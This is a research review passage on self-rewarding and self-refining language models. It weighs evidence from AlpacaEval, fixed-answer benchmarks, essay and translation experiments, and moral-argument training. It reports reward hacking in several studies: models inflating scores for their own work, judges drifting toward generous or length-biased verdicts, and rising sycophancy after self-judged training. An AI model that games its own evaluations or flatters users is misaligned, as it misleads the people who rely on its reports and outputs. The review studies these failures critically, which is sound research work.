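The AlpacaEval result is stronger evidence than the original paper's, because the length-corrected win rate rose by more than 16 points while responses barely grew longer. Some of that gain came from the initial fine-tuning, which brought the model to 25.5%, and the four rounds added the other 14 points.

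It is harder to tell how much the meta-judge contributed. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same kind of length control reached 35.5%, about 4 points less. On 805 prompts, the margin of error for the difference is nearly 5 points if the two results are independent, and somewhat less when both models answer the same prompts. The two methods also used different values of ρ, although raising ρ for the ordinary method brought it only to 35.8%. On Arena-Hard, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, with overlapping confidence intervals.

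The human rankings give little support to the claim that the model became a better judge. Its agreement with people rose to 66.6% after the second round but fell to 63.0% by the fourth, almost exactly where it had started. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers had by then drifted too far from the human-written ones in the test. That is possible, but this was the paper's only check that used human preferences, and it measured the model's grading; no human raters compared the answers.

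The meta-judge also developed a strong bias toward higher scores. When two gradings differed in score, it chose the higher one 63% of the time at first and almost 98% of the time after one round of training. As a result, the judge became more generous, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to distinguish a good answer from a better one. GPT-4 win rates kept rising anyway, so they would not have revealed this problem.

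### Repeats of the original method

Several later papers used ordinary self-rewarding as a baseline for a new method. Wu and colleagues' paper shares several authors with the original, but the others come from separate groups that had no stake in making the original look good. But these groups may have put less effort into tuning the baseline than into tuning their own method.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, replaced the grading prompt with a reward calculated from the model's probabilities. After DPO, an answer's reward is

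β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to answer y for prompt x, π_ref is the same for the model before that training, and β is a constant. A high value means that training made the answer more likely. The method, called DICE, subtracts a penalty for length from this reward. For their baseline, Chen and colleagues had the model grade its own answers with a prompt, without first teaching it to grade.

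Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found that two kinds of self-judgment in a self-rewarding Mistral 7B model, the grading prompt and the probability-based reward, disagreed on about half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. Their method trains the two to agree and uses only the pairs on which they do.

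As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones, so it learns less from each pair of chosen and rejected answers. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem. When they repeated the original method, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank ninefold. Their method takes rejected answers from the starting model when those are worse, and chosen answers from a temporary, further-trained model when those are better.

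The table shows how the original method did in each study on AlpacaEval 2.0, starting from the model just before self-rewarding began.

| Repeat of self-rewarding | Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, with length control | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25.1% to 35.4% | 25.5% to 35.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Zephyr 7B | 10.7% to 17.9% | 12.7% to 14.1% |
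| Chen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 15.5% to 22.4% | 18.2% to 21.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 6.4% to 7.2% | 10.7% to 10.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | 16.1% to 28.4% | 23.5% to 24.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 8.5% to 27.6% | 12.7% to 25.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% to 19.7% | 8.7% to 19.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 12.8% to 32.9% | 20.0% to 35.6% |

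Zhou and colleagues' result for Mistral 7B Instruct is the clearest case of longer answers being mistaken for better ones. The raw win rate rose by 12 points, slightly more than in the original paper, while answers grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. Correcting for length removed almost all of the gain. The researchers warn that self-rewarding may produce a "false improvement".

Wang and colleagues' results show that this does not always happen. Llama 3.1 70B, the closest in size to the original model, gained almost 16 points in length-controlled win rate. Results differ even for the same base model, as Mistral 7B gained nothing in one study and almost 13 points in the other.

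The quality of the training judge may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues tested their self-rewarding models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The model built on Mistral 7B chose correctly about half the time, no better than guessing, and the one built on Mistral 7B Instruct did so about 60% of the time. A model cannot learn much about quality from such labels, but it can learn a consistent bias, such as a preference for length. Wang and colleagues trained their models to judge using examples graded by GPT-4o, which probably made them better judges.

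But GPT-4o also judged all three chat benchmarks, which weakens the evaluation because the same model had helped teach the training judge what a good answer looks like. Wang and colleagues also reported each method's best round instead of its last, which tends to exaggerate gains slightly. Their 70B result is strong evidence that self-rewarding can move a model towards GPT-4o's preferences at a given length, but weaker evidence that people would see the same improvement.

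The study also tested whether self-judging has any advantage over using another judge. Using scores from Auto-J, a separate judging model, gave similar results for the 6-billion-parameter version and better results for the 13-billion one. Self-rewarding may therefore be useful mainly when a good external judge is unavailable or too expensive.

### Who judged the later methods

The new methods beat the original in these papers, but again mostly with GPT-4 as the judge. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval, where DICE raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B from 18.2% to 27.6%. They had tuned the constant β on AlpacaEval itself, so this gain comes partly from choosing settings that suited the test. To save money, they used Mistral Large, which had played no part in training, as the Arena-Hard judge. The same model's score there rose from 22.3% to 39.1%, which suggests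 that the improvement was not specific to GPT-4 judges. They found no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to judge AlpacaEval and GPT-4o to judge MT-Bench. Their method raised Mistral 7B Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, although its answers also grew from 1,576 to 2,161 characters. Wang and colleagues' method raised Llama 3.1 8B to 27.9%, compared with 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. *CREAM* (2024) relied mainly on fixed-answer tests and used GPT-4o to compare open-ended answers. On the fixed-answer tests, a probability-based version of self-rewarding improved Llama 3's scores only slightly and lowered Llama 2's. None of these papers used human raters in its main evaluation.

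*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) moves further from the original procedure by analysing a model whose reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that answer. Training on this reward raises the probability of answers that were already likely. Because each additional word usually lowers the probability of the whole answer, the reward should tend to favour short answers, whereas the bias seen in practice is towards long ones. The analysis therefore does not directly explain the gains from a five-point grading prompt.

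### Limits of the length correction

The length-controlled win rate is better evidence than the raw one but does not completely rule out length as an explanation. For each model, Dubois and colleagues' regression estimates a single effect of length across all 805 instructions. If a judge rewards extra length heavily in essays but hardly at all in factual answers, as it may, that single estimate would correct too little for essays and too much for factual answers.

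*One Bias After Another* (2026) found a similar problem in reward models. An overall correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 with all prompts pooled, but the average correlation among answers to the same prompt was still 0.116. Self-rewarding training compares answers to the same prompt, so this is the kind of bias that would affect it.

Forcing answers to be shorter doesn't solve the problem either, because some questions need a long answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments in which two ways of removing length bias more than doubled a reward model's errors on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Chen and colleagues saw a related effect when they doubled DICE's length penalty for the Zephyr model. Average length fell from 2,109 to 876 characters, and even the length-controlled win rate dropped, from 18.9% to 14.4%.

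## Results on tests with fixed answers

Correcting for length still leaves GPT-4 as the judge. The same methods look much weaker on fixed-answer tests and mechanical checks, which need no judge. Self-Refine made more programs run faster but barely changed maths scores. Self-rewarding training lowered most of the fixed-answer scores that Yuan and colleagues reported, even as the GPT-4 win rate doubled. A later variant that judges individual steps of a solution raised maths scores, though by less than its averages suggest.

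### Maths, code and word lists in Self-Refine

The maths problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with 1,319 test questions. In the second row, the loop rewrote an answer only if the answer key showed it was wrong.

| Score | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems solved | 64.1% to 64.1% | 74.8% to 75.0% | 92.9% to 93.1% |
| Maths problems solved, with the answer key | 64.1% to 68.9% | 74.8% to 76.2% | 92.9% to 93.8% |
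| Programs made faster | 14.8% to 23.0% | 23.9% to 27.5% | 27.3% to 36.0% |
| Required words included | 28.0% to 37.0% | 44.0% to 67.0% | 15.0% to 45.0% |

The last row comes from an earlier version of the paper, which scored the writing task on word coverage alone. The later version added GPT-4's preference to the score and reported larger gains.

In maths, a gain of 0.2 points is about three problems. Madaan and colleagues explain that the models could not tell when they had made a mistake. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, although about 25% of its first answers were wrong. Even if every answer it criticised was wrong, it missed about three-quarters of its errors.

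The paper's main text reports a gain of more than 5 points when an outside source identifies the wrong answers, but the largest gain in its appendix is 4.8 points and the other two are about 1. Even with the answer key showing which answers were wrong, the models corrected only 6% to 13% of them. Evidently, identifying a wrong answer is not enough for the model to find and fix the mistake. The researchers examined 35 failed refinements in maths and code and attributed 94% of them to the feedback, which usually proposed an unsuitable fix or put the error in the wrong place.

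It is also unclear how much outside help the models had in the main maths result. According to the maths appendix, the correct answer determined when the loop moved on. This may describe only the second row of the table, but if it also applies to the first, the models had help even with their gain of 0.2 points.

A slow program is easier to criticise because the cause is often visible in the code. In one example, the program used nested loops to try every combination of coins. The feedback identified the loops as the problem, and the rewrite used a standard technique that avoids them. The gains for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are about twice the margin of error for 1,000 programs, while ChatGPT's gain of 3.6 points is borderline. A separate test on an unnamed model provides good evidence that the feedback itself helped. The share of programs made faster was 9.7% at first, 10.4% after two rounds of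 rewriting without feedback, and 15.6% after two rounds with it.

Constrained writing gained the most. This could be because a missing word should be even easier to notice, but the first prompt is a simpler explanation.

### Better first prompts and missing answer keys

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted that Self-Refine's first prompt for constrained writing did not clearly tell the model to use all the required words. The feedback step did, so the model received the full task only on its second attempt. When they repeated the experiment with a newer version of ChatGPT, refinement raised the share of required words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they told the model at the start to include every word, it used 81.8% on the first attempt, and refinement lowered that to 75.1%.

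One call with a clear prompt therefore did better than seven calls with a vague one. The test covers only one model and one task, but it removes the best evidence that noticing missing words produced the gain. The objection applies less to code optimisation, where Self-Refine's first prompt already included pairs of slow and fast programs.

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction on reasoning tasks with and without the answer key. Earlier studies had reported large gains, but they used the key to stop the model from changing answers that were already right.

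| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, with answer key | Two rounds, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, a model can raise its score by guessing if the answer key is used to tell it when it is wrong. A model that guessed among the remaining four options, then among three if it was wrong again, would correct half of its initial errors. This would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%, close to the 89.7% reported.

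There is strong evidence that self-correction failed to help these models, but weaker evidence that it harmed the better ones. Some prompts told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that the answer has problems. With three prompts that were more neutral, GPT-4 Turbo's GSM8K score fell from 91.5% to between 88% and 91% after one round, a loss of one to seven correct answers on a sample of 200 questions.

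Huang and colleagues also compared methods that use the same number of answers. Several copies of ChatGPT debated each GSM8K problem, producing nine answers in all, and solved 83.0% of the problems. Taking the most common of nine separate answers solved 88.2%. A gain over a single answer can therefore come entirely from the extra attempts, not the criticism.

### Self-correction in newer models

Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) of Nokia Bell Labs tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause (causal reasoning).

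The effect depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then accuracy changes by

(1 − a)r − ah.

On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers (r = 35.0%) and changed 44 of its 230 right answers to wrong ones (h = 19.1%). Its score rose by 25.5 points because it started at only 17%. With the same two rates, a model that started at 90% would lose almost 14 points, and the break-even point is about 65%. The low starting score is suspicious, since Huang and colleagues measured 62% for Llama 2 70B, an older but larger model. A poor first prompt or cut-off answers may have lowered the starting score and left errors that were easy to repair.

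Newer models improve reliably when they can check an answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that satisfy them, which are hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of the answers from right to wrong.

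The results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, call for more caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5% on the multiple-choice questions, but it abandoned more than three-quarters of the answers it had initially got right. Its initial score was also low enough that changing its answers at random could have raised it.

Across the subtasks of a reasoning benchmark, Stav and colleagues found larger gains where answers were more checkable (rank correlation 0.65). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated how checkable each subtask was, so the correlation still depends on model judgment.

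Finding the fault also seems to be the main obstacle in longer answers. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields including law, maths and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marked each answer against a checklist, which is more objective than asking which answer is better but still requires a judge. Over five attempts without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. Claude Opus 4.1 gained almost 80 points and reached 98.4% when it was told which checklist items it had missed. Part of that gain is unsurprising, because naming the items tells the model much of what a good answer should contain.

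Many recent models also check their work before giving a final answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in a model's reasoning with the final one and concluded that accuracy depended mainly on the first. The models checked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Small models have also shown gains. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a criticism step to refinement raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 55.6% to 58.0%. That is 12 more of the test's 500 problems, which could easily be chance.

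### Nine benchmarks from M1 to M3

Yuan and colleagues ran nine fixed-answer tests on their self-rewarding models. The table compares the SFT baseline with M1 and M3, the models before and after two rounds of self-rewarding.

| Test | Subject | SFT baseline | M1 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 76.5% | 78.1% | 72.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 56.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% |
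| HellaSwag | Plausible continuations | 85.2% | 85.0% | 83.3% |
| SIQA | Social situations | 51.5% | 53.0% | 49.3% |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 82.6% | 82.9% | 80.8% |
| GSM8K | School maths | 50.7% | 60.3% | 57.7% |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 69.8% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| OBQA | Elementary science | 57.8% | 57.6% | 58.4% |
| Natural Questions | Factual search queries | 34.4% | 35.5% | 31.9% |

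Between M1 and M3, seven scores fell, one stayed level and one rose slightly. Yuan and colleagues say that the models "did not lose ability" on these benchmarks and performed roughly on par with the baselines. This is fair for MMLU, and on GSM8K M3 remained well above the SFT baseline. But that lead came from M1's training on human-checked gradings, and self-rewarding then reduced it. The 2.6-point drop on GSM8K is within the margin of error on its own, but all seven falling scores dropped in both rounds, which makes chance an unlikely explanation.

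The paper attributes the losses to its prompts, which came from or imitated Open Assistant conversations and have little to do with the skills these tests measure. It compares the losses to the "alignment tax" that OpenAI saw when RLHF lowered some benchmark scores. Irrelevant training data readily explains why scores did not rise, but it explains a fall only if training also displaced something useful. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

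Yuan and colleagues also caution that five of the tests, including ARC-Challenge, count the option the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. Training that changes how a model writes could shift those probabilities without removing knowledge. This does not explain the results on GSM8K and Natural Questions, where the model writes its own answer. But Natural Questions requires an exact match with the key, so a model that has learned to write at length could lose marks for a correct but wordy reply.

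### Judging single steps of a solution

Irrelevant prompts were evidently not the whole problem, because training on maths questions did not fix it. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary self-rewarding, with a score for each complete solution, on two models already specialised in maths. Over three rounds, the average on six maths tests rose from 51.9% to 53.1% for the 7B model and fell from 57.1% to 55.8% for the 72B model.

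In their own method, the model judges one step at a time. It writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs, and each candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins. The best candidate becomes part of the solution, and the best and worst form a training pair for DPO. If all six tie, the model goes back a step. Comparing steps is apparently easier than grading whole solutions. In a side test, GPT-4o agreed with people 88% of the time when comparing pairs of steps but only 32% when scoring solutions, although scores leave more room for disagreement.

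| Score | 7B, before | 7B, after three rounds | 72B, before | 72B, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.5% | 88.8% | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| MATH | 69.5% | 73.3% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 61.8% | 65.2% | 67.3% | 68.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.0% | 38.7% | 41.8% | 44.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 23.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% | 57.5% |
| Average | 51.3% | 55.7% | 55.9% | 60.6% |

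All twelve scores rose, and because these tests have fixed answers, a judge's preference for length or style could not have caused the increase. But the averages exaggerate the gain because they give the two smallest tests as much weight as the others. AIME has 30 problems and AMC has 40, so the 72B model's gains there amount to three and five problems, respectively. On the other four tests, its average gain was only 1.3 points, and the 7B model's was 2.6. The most convincing result is the 7B model's score on MATH, which rose in every round.

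Both models' training as judges came partly from outside sources. Zhang and colleagues first trained them on step comparisons on which OpenAI's o1 and a separate reward model agreed, and that reward model had been trained on a public set of labelled reasoning steps. The models' accuracy as judges then hardly changed over the three rounds, staying near 92% for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. The experiment therefore shows that a model with a well-trained judge can use it to improve its own maths, but gives little evidence that the judge also improves over the rounds.

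### Helpfulness and ethics without an answer key

M3 may have become more useful for advice and writing while forgetting some facts, so its lower scores do not show that GPT-4 was wrong to prefer it. Mechanical checks can also give bad writing a high score. One of Self-Refine's example sentences, "The horse catches the lasso and rides on it", makes no sense but scores 80% on a count of required words because it contains four of the five.

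Poor self-correction in maths is also weak evidence against Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may recognise an inappropriate reply more easily than a reasoning error, although they cite other work for this and did not test it. An answer key for ethics would still depend on judgment, because somebody has to decide which moral answers count as correct, even in tests built on stories with a stated moral, such as the fable test in the next section.

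## Experiments that set a model's own scores against outside ratings

The most direct way to check a model's scores for its own work is to have someone else rate the same work, or to test it another way. Three experiments did this between 2024 and 2026, on essays, translations and moral arguments. On essays and translations, the models' scores rose much more than outside ratings justified. On moral arguments, a model trained on its own verdicts became more decisive, but its moral judgment did not improve on outside tests.

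### One model as author and judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one model act as both judge and author in editing college application essays. The judge scored an essay against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote the essay using that feedback. The rubric covered grammar, depth, detail and style, each out of 10, plus an overall score. The researchers began with 23 essays collected in 2019, so students almost certainly wrote them without a language model. Each essay went through five rounds of editing under each of four settings, which produced 92 sequences each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

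The human raters used the same rubric. They were 23 freelancers from the hiring site Upwork, all native English speakers with a humanities degree or a job teaching humanities. The researchers first tested them on essays of known quality. Three raters scored each essay, for about 2,800 ratings. No rater saw two versions from the same sequence, so none could give an essay credit for having improved. The raters had no stake in the method, which made them more independent than the authors who rated outputs in Self-Refine.

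With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed and levelled off, while the human scores stalled, then fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the rest of the rubric, human scores stayed flat or fell after the first round.

One GPT-3.5 sequence began with a student's essay about leading a choral speaking team. The judge gave it 5 for detail, citing a lack of vivid sensory descriptions. The author model mostly reworded the essay, changing a wind "howling so loudly" to one that "howled loudly". The judge then raised the detail score to 8, citing the essay's vivid sensory descriptions. Two rounds later, the author model returned the essay unchanged and the judge lowered the detail score from 9 to 7, so the scores were evidently noisy as well as inflated.

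In the four settings, each role could see either one or three rounds of the earlier conversation. The gap between the judge and the human raters appeared when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and it was larger with three than with one. When the roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. The mismatched pairs saw more text than the pair that saw one round each, so the amount of text alone cannot explain this pattern. But each setting started from only 23 essays, and finding a significant gap in one setting and not in another does not prove that the settings differ.

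A second check gives better evidence that the conversation mattered. GPT-3.5 also scored each essay without seeing any earlier versions or feedback, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge are vulnerable to the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but that should have inflated the scores given without the history as well. Something in the conversation probably had a larger effect. For example, the judge may have given higher scores when the author followed its advice, whether or not the essay got better.

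Later work confirms that showing a judge an earlier score can change the score it gives. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts out of 5. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave a low earlier score, chosen at random. The note lowered the average score given by seven of the eight models, by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because low earlier scores pulled later ones down, this effect alone would not explain why GPT-3.5's scores kept climbing.

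GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less. The human scores lagged behind its own in the middle rounds and then rose, so its later edits probably improved the essays. Two models are too few to show that stronger models generally have this advantage.

### Translations that the models scored as nearly perfect

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a refinement loop that hid the history from the model, showing it only the latest version or feedback at each step, and the model's scores still became inflated. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, Llama 2 7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE on three tasks: translating Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English; writing a text that contains about 30 given words; and solving problems from the MATH test.

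Their main measure is the average amount by which a model overrates its work. If s_i is the model's expected score for its own output i, and q_i is the output's true quality on the same scale, then

Bias = (1/n) Σ (s_i − q_i).

An average can hide lopsided errors, so they added a second measure, distance skewness. With d_i = s_i − q_i, it is

1 − Σ|d_i − d_j| / Σ|d_i + d_j|,

where both sums run over all pairs i and j, including each output paired with itself. The result is 0 if the errors are symmetric around zero, and 1 if the model overrates everything by the same amount. For example, a model that overrates one text by 3 points and underrates three others by 1 point each has a bias of 0 but a skewness of 0.33.

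Translations lost 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one, with a minimum score of −25. The table gives average scores for translations from Yoruba before refinement and after ten rounds.

| Model | Human score | Model's own score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 to −15.1 | −6.9 to −0.5 | 8.1 to 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 to −21.9 | −2.6 to 0.0 | 19.6 to 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 to −18.3 | −8.9 to −0.7 | 8.4 to 17.6 |

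The paper reports an initial bias of 9.6 for Gemini, but the two averages in the paper give 8.4. By the end, all three models rated their own translations as almost free of errors, while the human scores had hardly changed.

One graduate student supplied the human scores for 50 examples by comparing each translation with a reference. This is a small check, but the rater's strictness cannot explain why the gap grew, because a strict rater would have marked both stages down. For most of the translation results, Xu and colleagues used BLEURT, a program that scores how closely a translation matches a reference, and rescaled its scores to match human ones. These scores also showed no real improvement from the models' own feedback.

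In one example, the Yoruba sentence says that some mice that used to be diabetic no longer are. GPT-4 first translated it as four rats developing diabetes, which reverses the meaning. Its rewrites changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently" but kept the mistake. GPT-4's score for its translation rose from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score began and ended at −11. By another automatic measure, the models' translations became more fluent and easier to understand, so the models may have been rewarding those qualities.

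Some of the growth in bias comes from the procedure itself. The loop kept a rewrite only if the model scored it higher, so the recorded score could never fall. Suppose several translations are equally good and the judge's errors are random, with standard deviation σ. The highest-scored translation will be overrated by about 1.0σ on average with four candidates and about 2.1σ with 32. The gap therefore grows even if the model is not biased toward its own output.

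The same applies to the paper's test of self-rewarding, which involved no training. Three open models each wrote up to 32 translations of a sentence and chose the one they scored highest. Going from one translation to 32 raised Llama 2's bias from 8.8 to 20.9 and DeepSeekMoE's from 14.8 to 18.5. Selection can account for the increase, but not for the bias already present with one translation.

A model can give itself inflated scores even when its output really improves. On the word task, GPT-3.5 included every required word in about 2% of its first drafts and in about 20% by the fifth round, after which progress stalled. Its own estimate of its success rose faster. The first prompt already asked for exact matches of the given words, so this experiment avoids the objection that Self-Refine's version of the task began with a vague prompt.

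Larger models were somewhat less prone to the bias, which levelled off after about five rounds for Llama 2 70B but kept growing for the 7B and 13B versions. Outside feedback helped more than size did. Xu and colleagues used a program that compares each translation with the reference and reports the location, type and severity of each error, without giving the correction. With this feedback, the BLEURT scores of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini rose steadily. In the example about the mice, the human score went from −11 to −1 in two rewrites. As with the answer keys in maths, though, the feedback came from a source that had the right answer. An outside judge without a reference might not have helped as much.

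*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model using its own verdicts on its answers to maths problems. On the GSM8K test, the share of answers the model judged correct rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about 3 points. This is strong evidence that optimising against the judge caused the inflation. The effect was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, a stricter judge that accepted 13% of its own wrong answers before training, compared with 65% for the smaller model.

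### An early test of moral self-correction

Maths answers and reference translations give an outside standard that is hard to dispute. Moral questions rarely have one, but *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) tested self-correction on two narrow moral problems, stereotyping and discrimination, without using a judge. RLHF-trained models answered the same questions under three conditions: the question alone, the question with an instruction to avoid bias, and the question with that instruction and a request to reason about how to follow it before answering.

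One test was BBQ, the stereotype test from the public-constitution study. If a question leaves out the relevant facts, the right answer is that nobody can tell. For the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, the instruction cut the bias score by about 43%, or by about 84% with the reasoning step added. Accuracy stayed high on the questions that did supply the facts, so the model wasn't avoiding bias by always claiming not to know.

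Another test was harder to interpret. The model advised a law professor on whether to admit a student to a class, and the researchers changed only the student's race. With the plain question, the largest model was 3 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. With the instruction and reasoning, it was 7 points more likely. With the instruction alone, the difference went from 15 points against Black students early in RLHF training to 10 points in their favour at the end.

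Ganguli and colleagues don't say which outcome is right, because that may depend on the context and local law. The test can measure how much an instruction changes the model's behavior, but people still have to decide what amount of change is appropriate.

Later papers dispute how general this ability is. Ganguli and colleagues found it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) contests that threshold. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that performance stabilizes over repeated rounds. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) argues that models are not morally sensitive and cannot use outside feedback well when correcting themselves. This is compatible with the BBQ result, because a model could reduce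 its measured bias by following an instruction without being morally sensitive.

### Training on self-judged moral arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which researchers went beyond instructions and trained a model on its own judgments of moral arguments. They hoped that a model that learned to argue better would also judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to confirm that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. They then asked Gemma 4 4B, a small Google model, to argue each dilemma from five assigned standpoints, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics.

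The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and compared every pair in both orders, giving 56 verdicts per prompt. If the verdict on a pair changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The results set the reward, with a penalty for answers longer than the others in the group. Because the model judged its own answers, the judge also changed during training.

Before training, the researchers checked the judge against crowd ratings of 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. The judge picked the same winner in both presentation orders for about two-thirds of the pairs, and 78.5% of those picks matched the crowd's preference. Across all pairs, it agreed with people in 52%, disagreed in 14% and left 34% undecided. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model, was only slightly more accurate on the pairs it decided (80.4%), but it left just 11% undecided. The small judge's accuracy was 93% where people strongly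 preferred one argument and 55%, close to chance, where they had little preference.

The next table compares the model before and after training on tests that it had not trained on.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the user from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing, scored by the model itself | 5.2% | 7.5% |
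| Accepts the user's framing, scored by Gemma 4 31B | 54.3% | 58.6% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The first row comes from ambiguous moral scenarios, where the trained model changed its verdict less than half as often. The next three rows use ELEPHANT, a test of sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) in personal advice. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced ELEPHANT, gives the example of someone who asks how to become more fearless after nearly being hit by a car while longboarding. A reply that only offers tips accepts the person's framing, while one that defends fear as reasonable challenges it.

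The two framing rows show how much the scorer matters. Gemma 4 31B found about ten times as many cases as the smaller Gemma model in the same replies, and their agreement on individual replies was barely better than chance (kappa 0.08). Cheng and colleagues had checked their own scorer, GPT-4o, against three human annotators, but nobody checked either Gemma model this way. Both models found an increase, which the larger one put at 4.3 points (95% interval 1.5 to 7.0), so the evidence that cases increased is stronger than the evidence for how common they are.

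The fables come from *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), a set of 709 stories with five possible morals each. In one, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf refuses to pay. The correct moral is "Expect no reward for serving the wicked." The test measures understanding of a story as much as moral judgment, so the model's 3.1-point drop is only modest evidence that its moral judgment got worse. The training setup also seems to have contributed to the drop. The main version trained the model only on its visible answers, and a variant that also trained it on its private reasoning was 2.1 points more accurate on the fables.

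### Why a validated judge did not produce better judgment

A moral judgment is consistent if it stays the same when only something irrelevant changes, such as the order of the options. To be valid, it must also be right, or at least not depend on a mistaken premise. A model that always recommended the harshest option would give the same verdict in either order, but it would often be wrong. Consistency is still worth testing, because a model whose verdict depends on the order must be wrong in at least one of the two cases.

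Siding with both parties to a conflict is also a failure of consistency, because it requires inconsistent moral judgments, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues treat how often a model does this as a test of validity, but their result can also mean that the model became more consistent in one respect and not in another. Its verdicts came to depend less on the order of the options, but just as much as before on who was telling the story. It became less consistent when judging arguments, as the share of its verdicts on the human-written pairs that changed with the order rose from 29.9% before training to 38.5% after.

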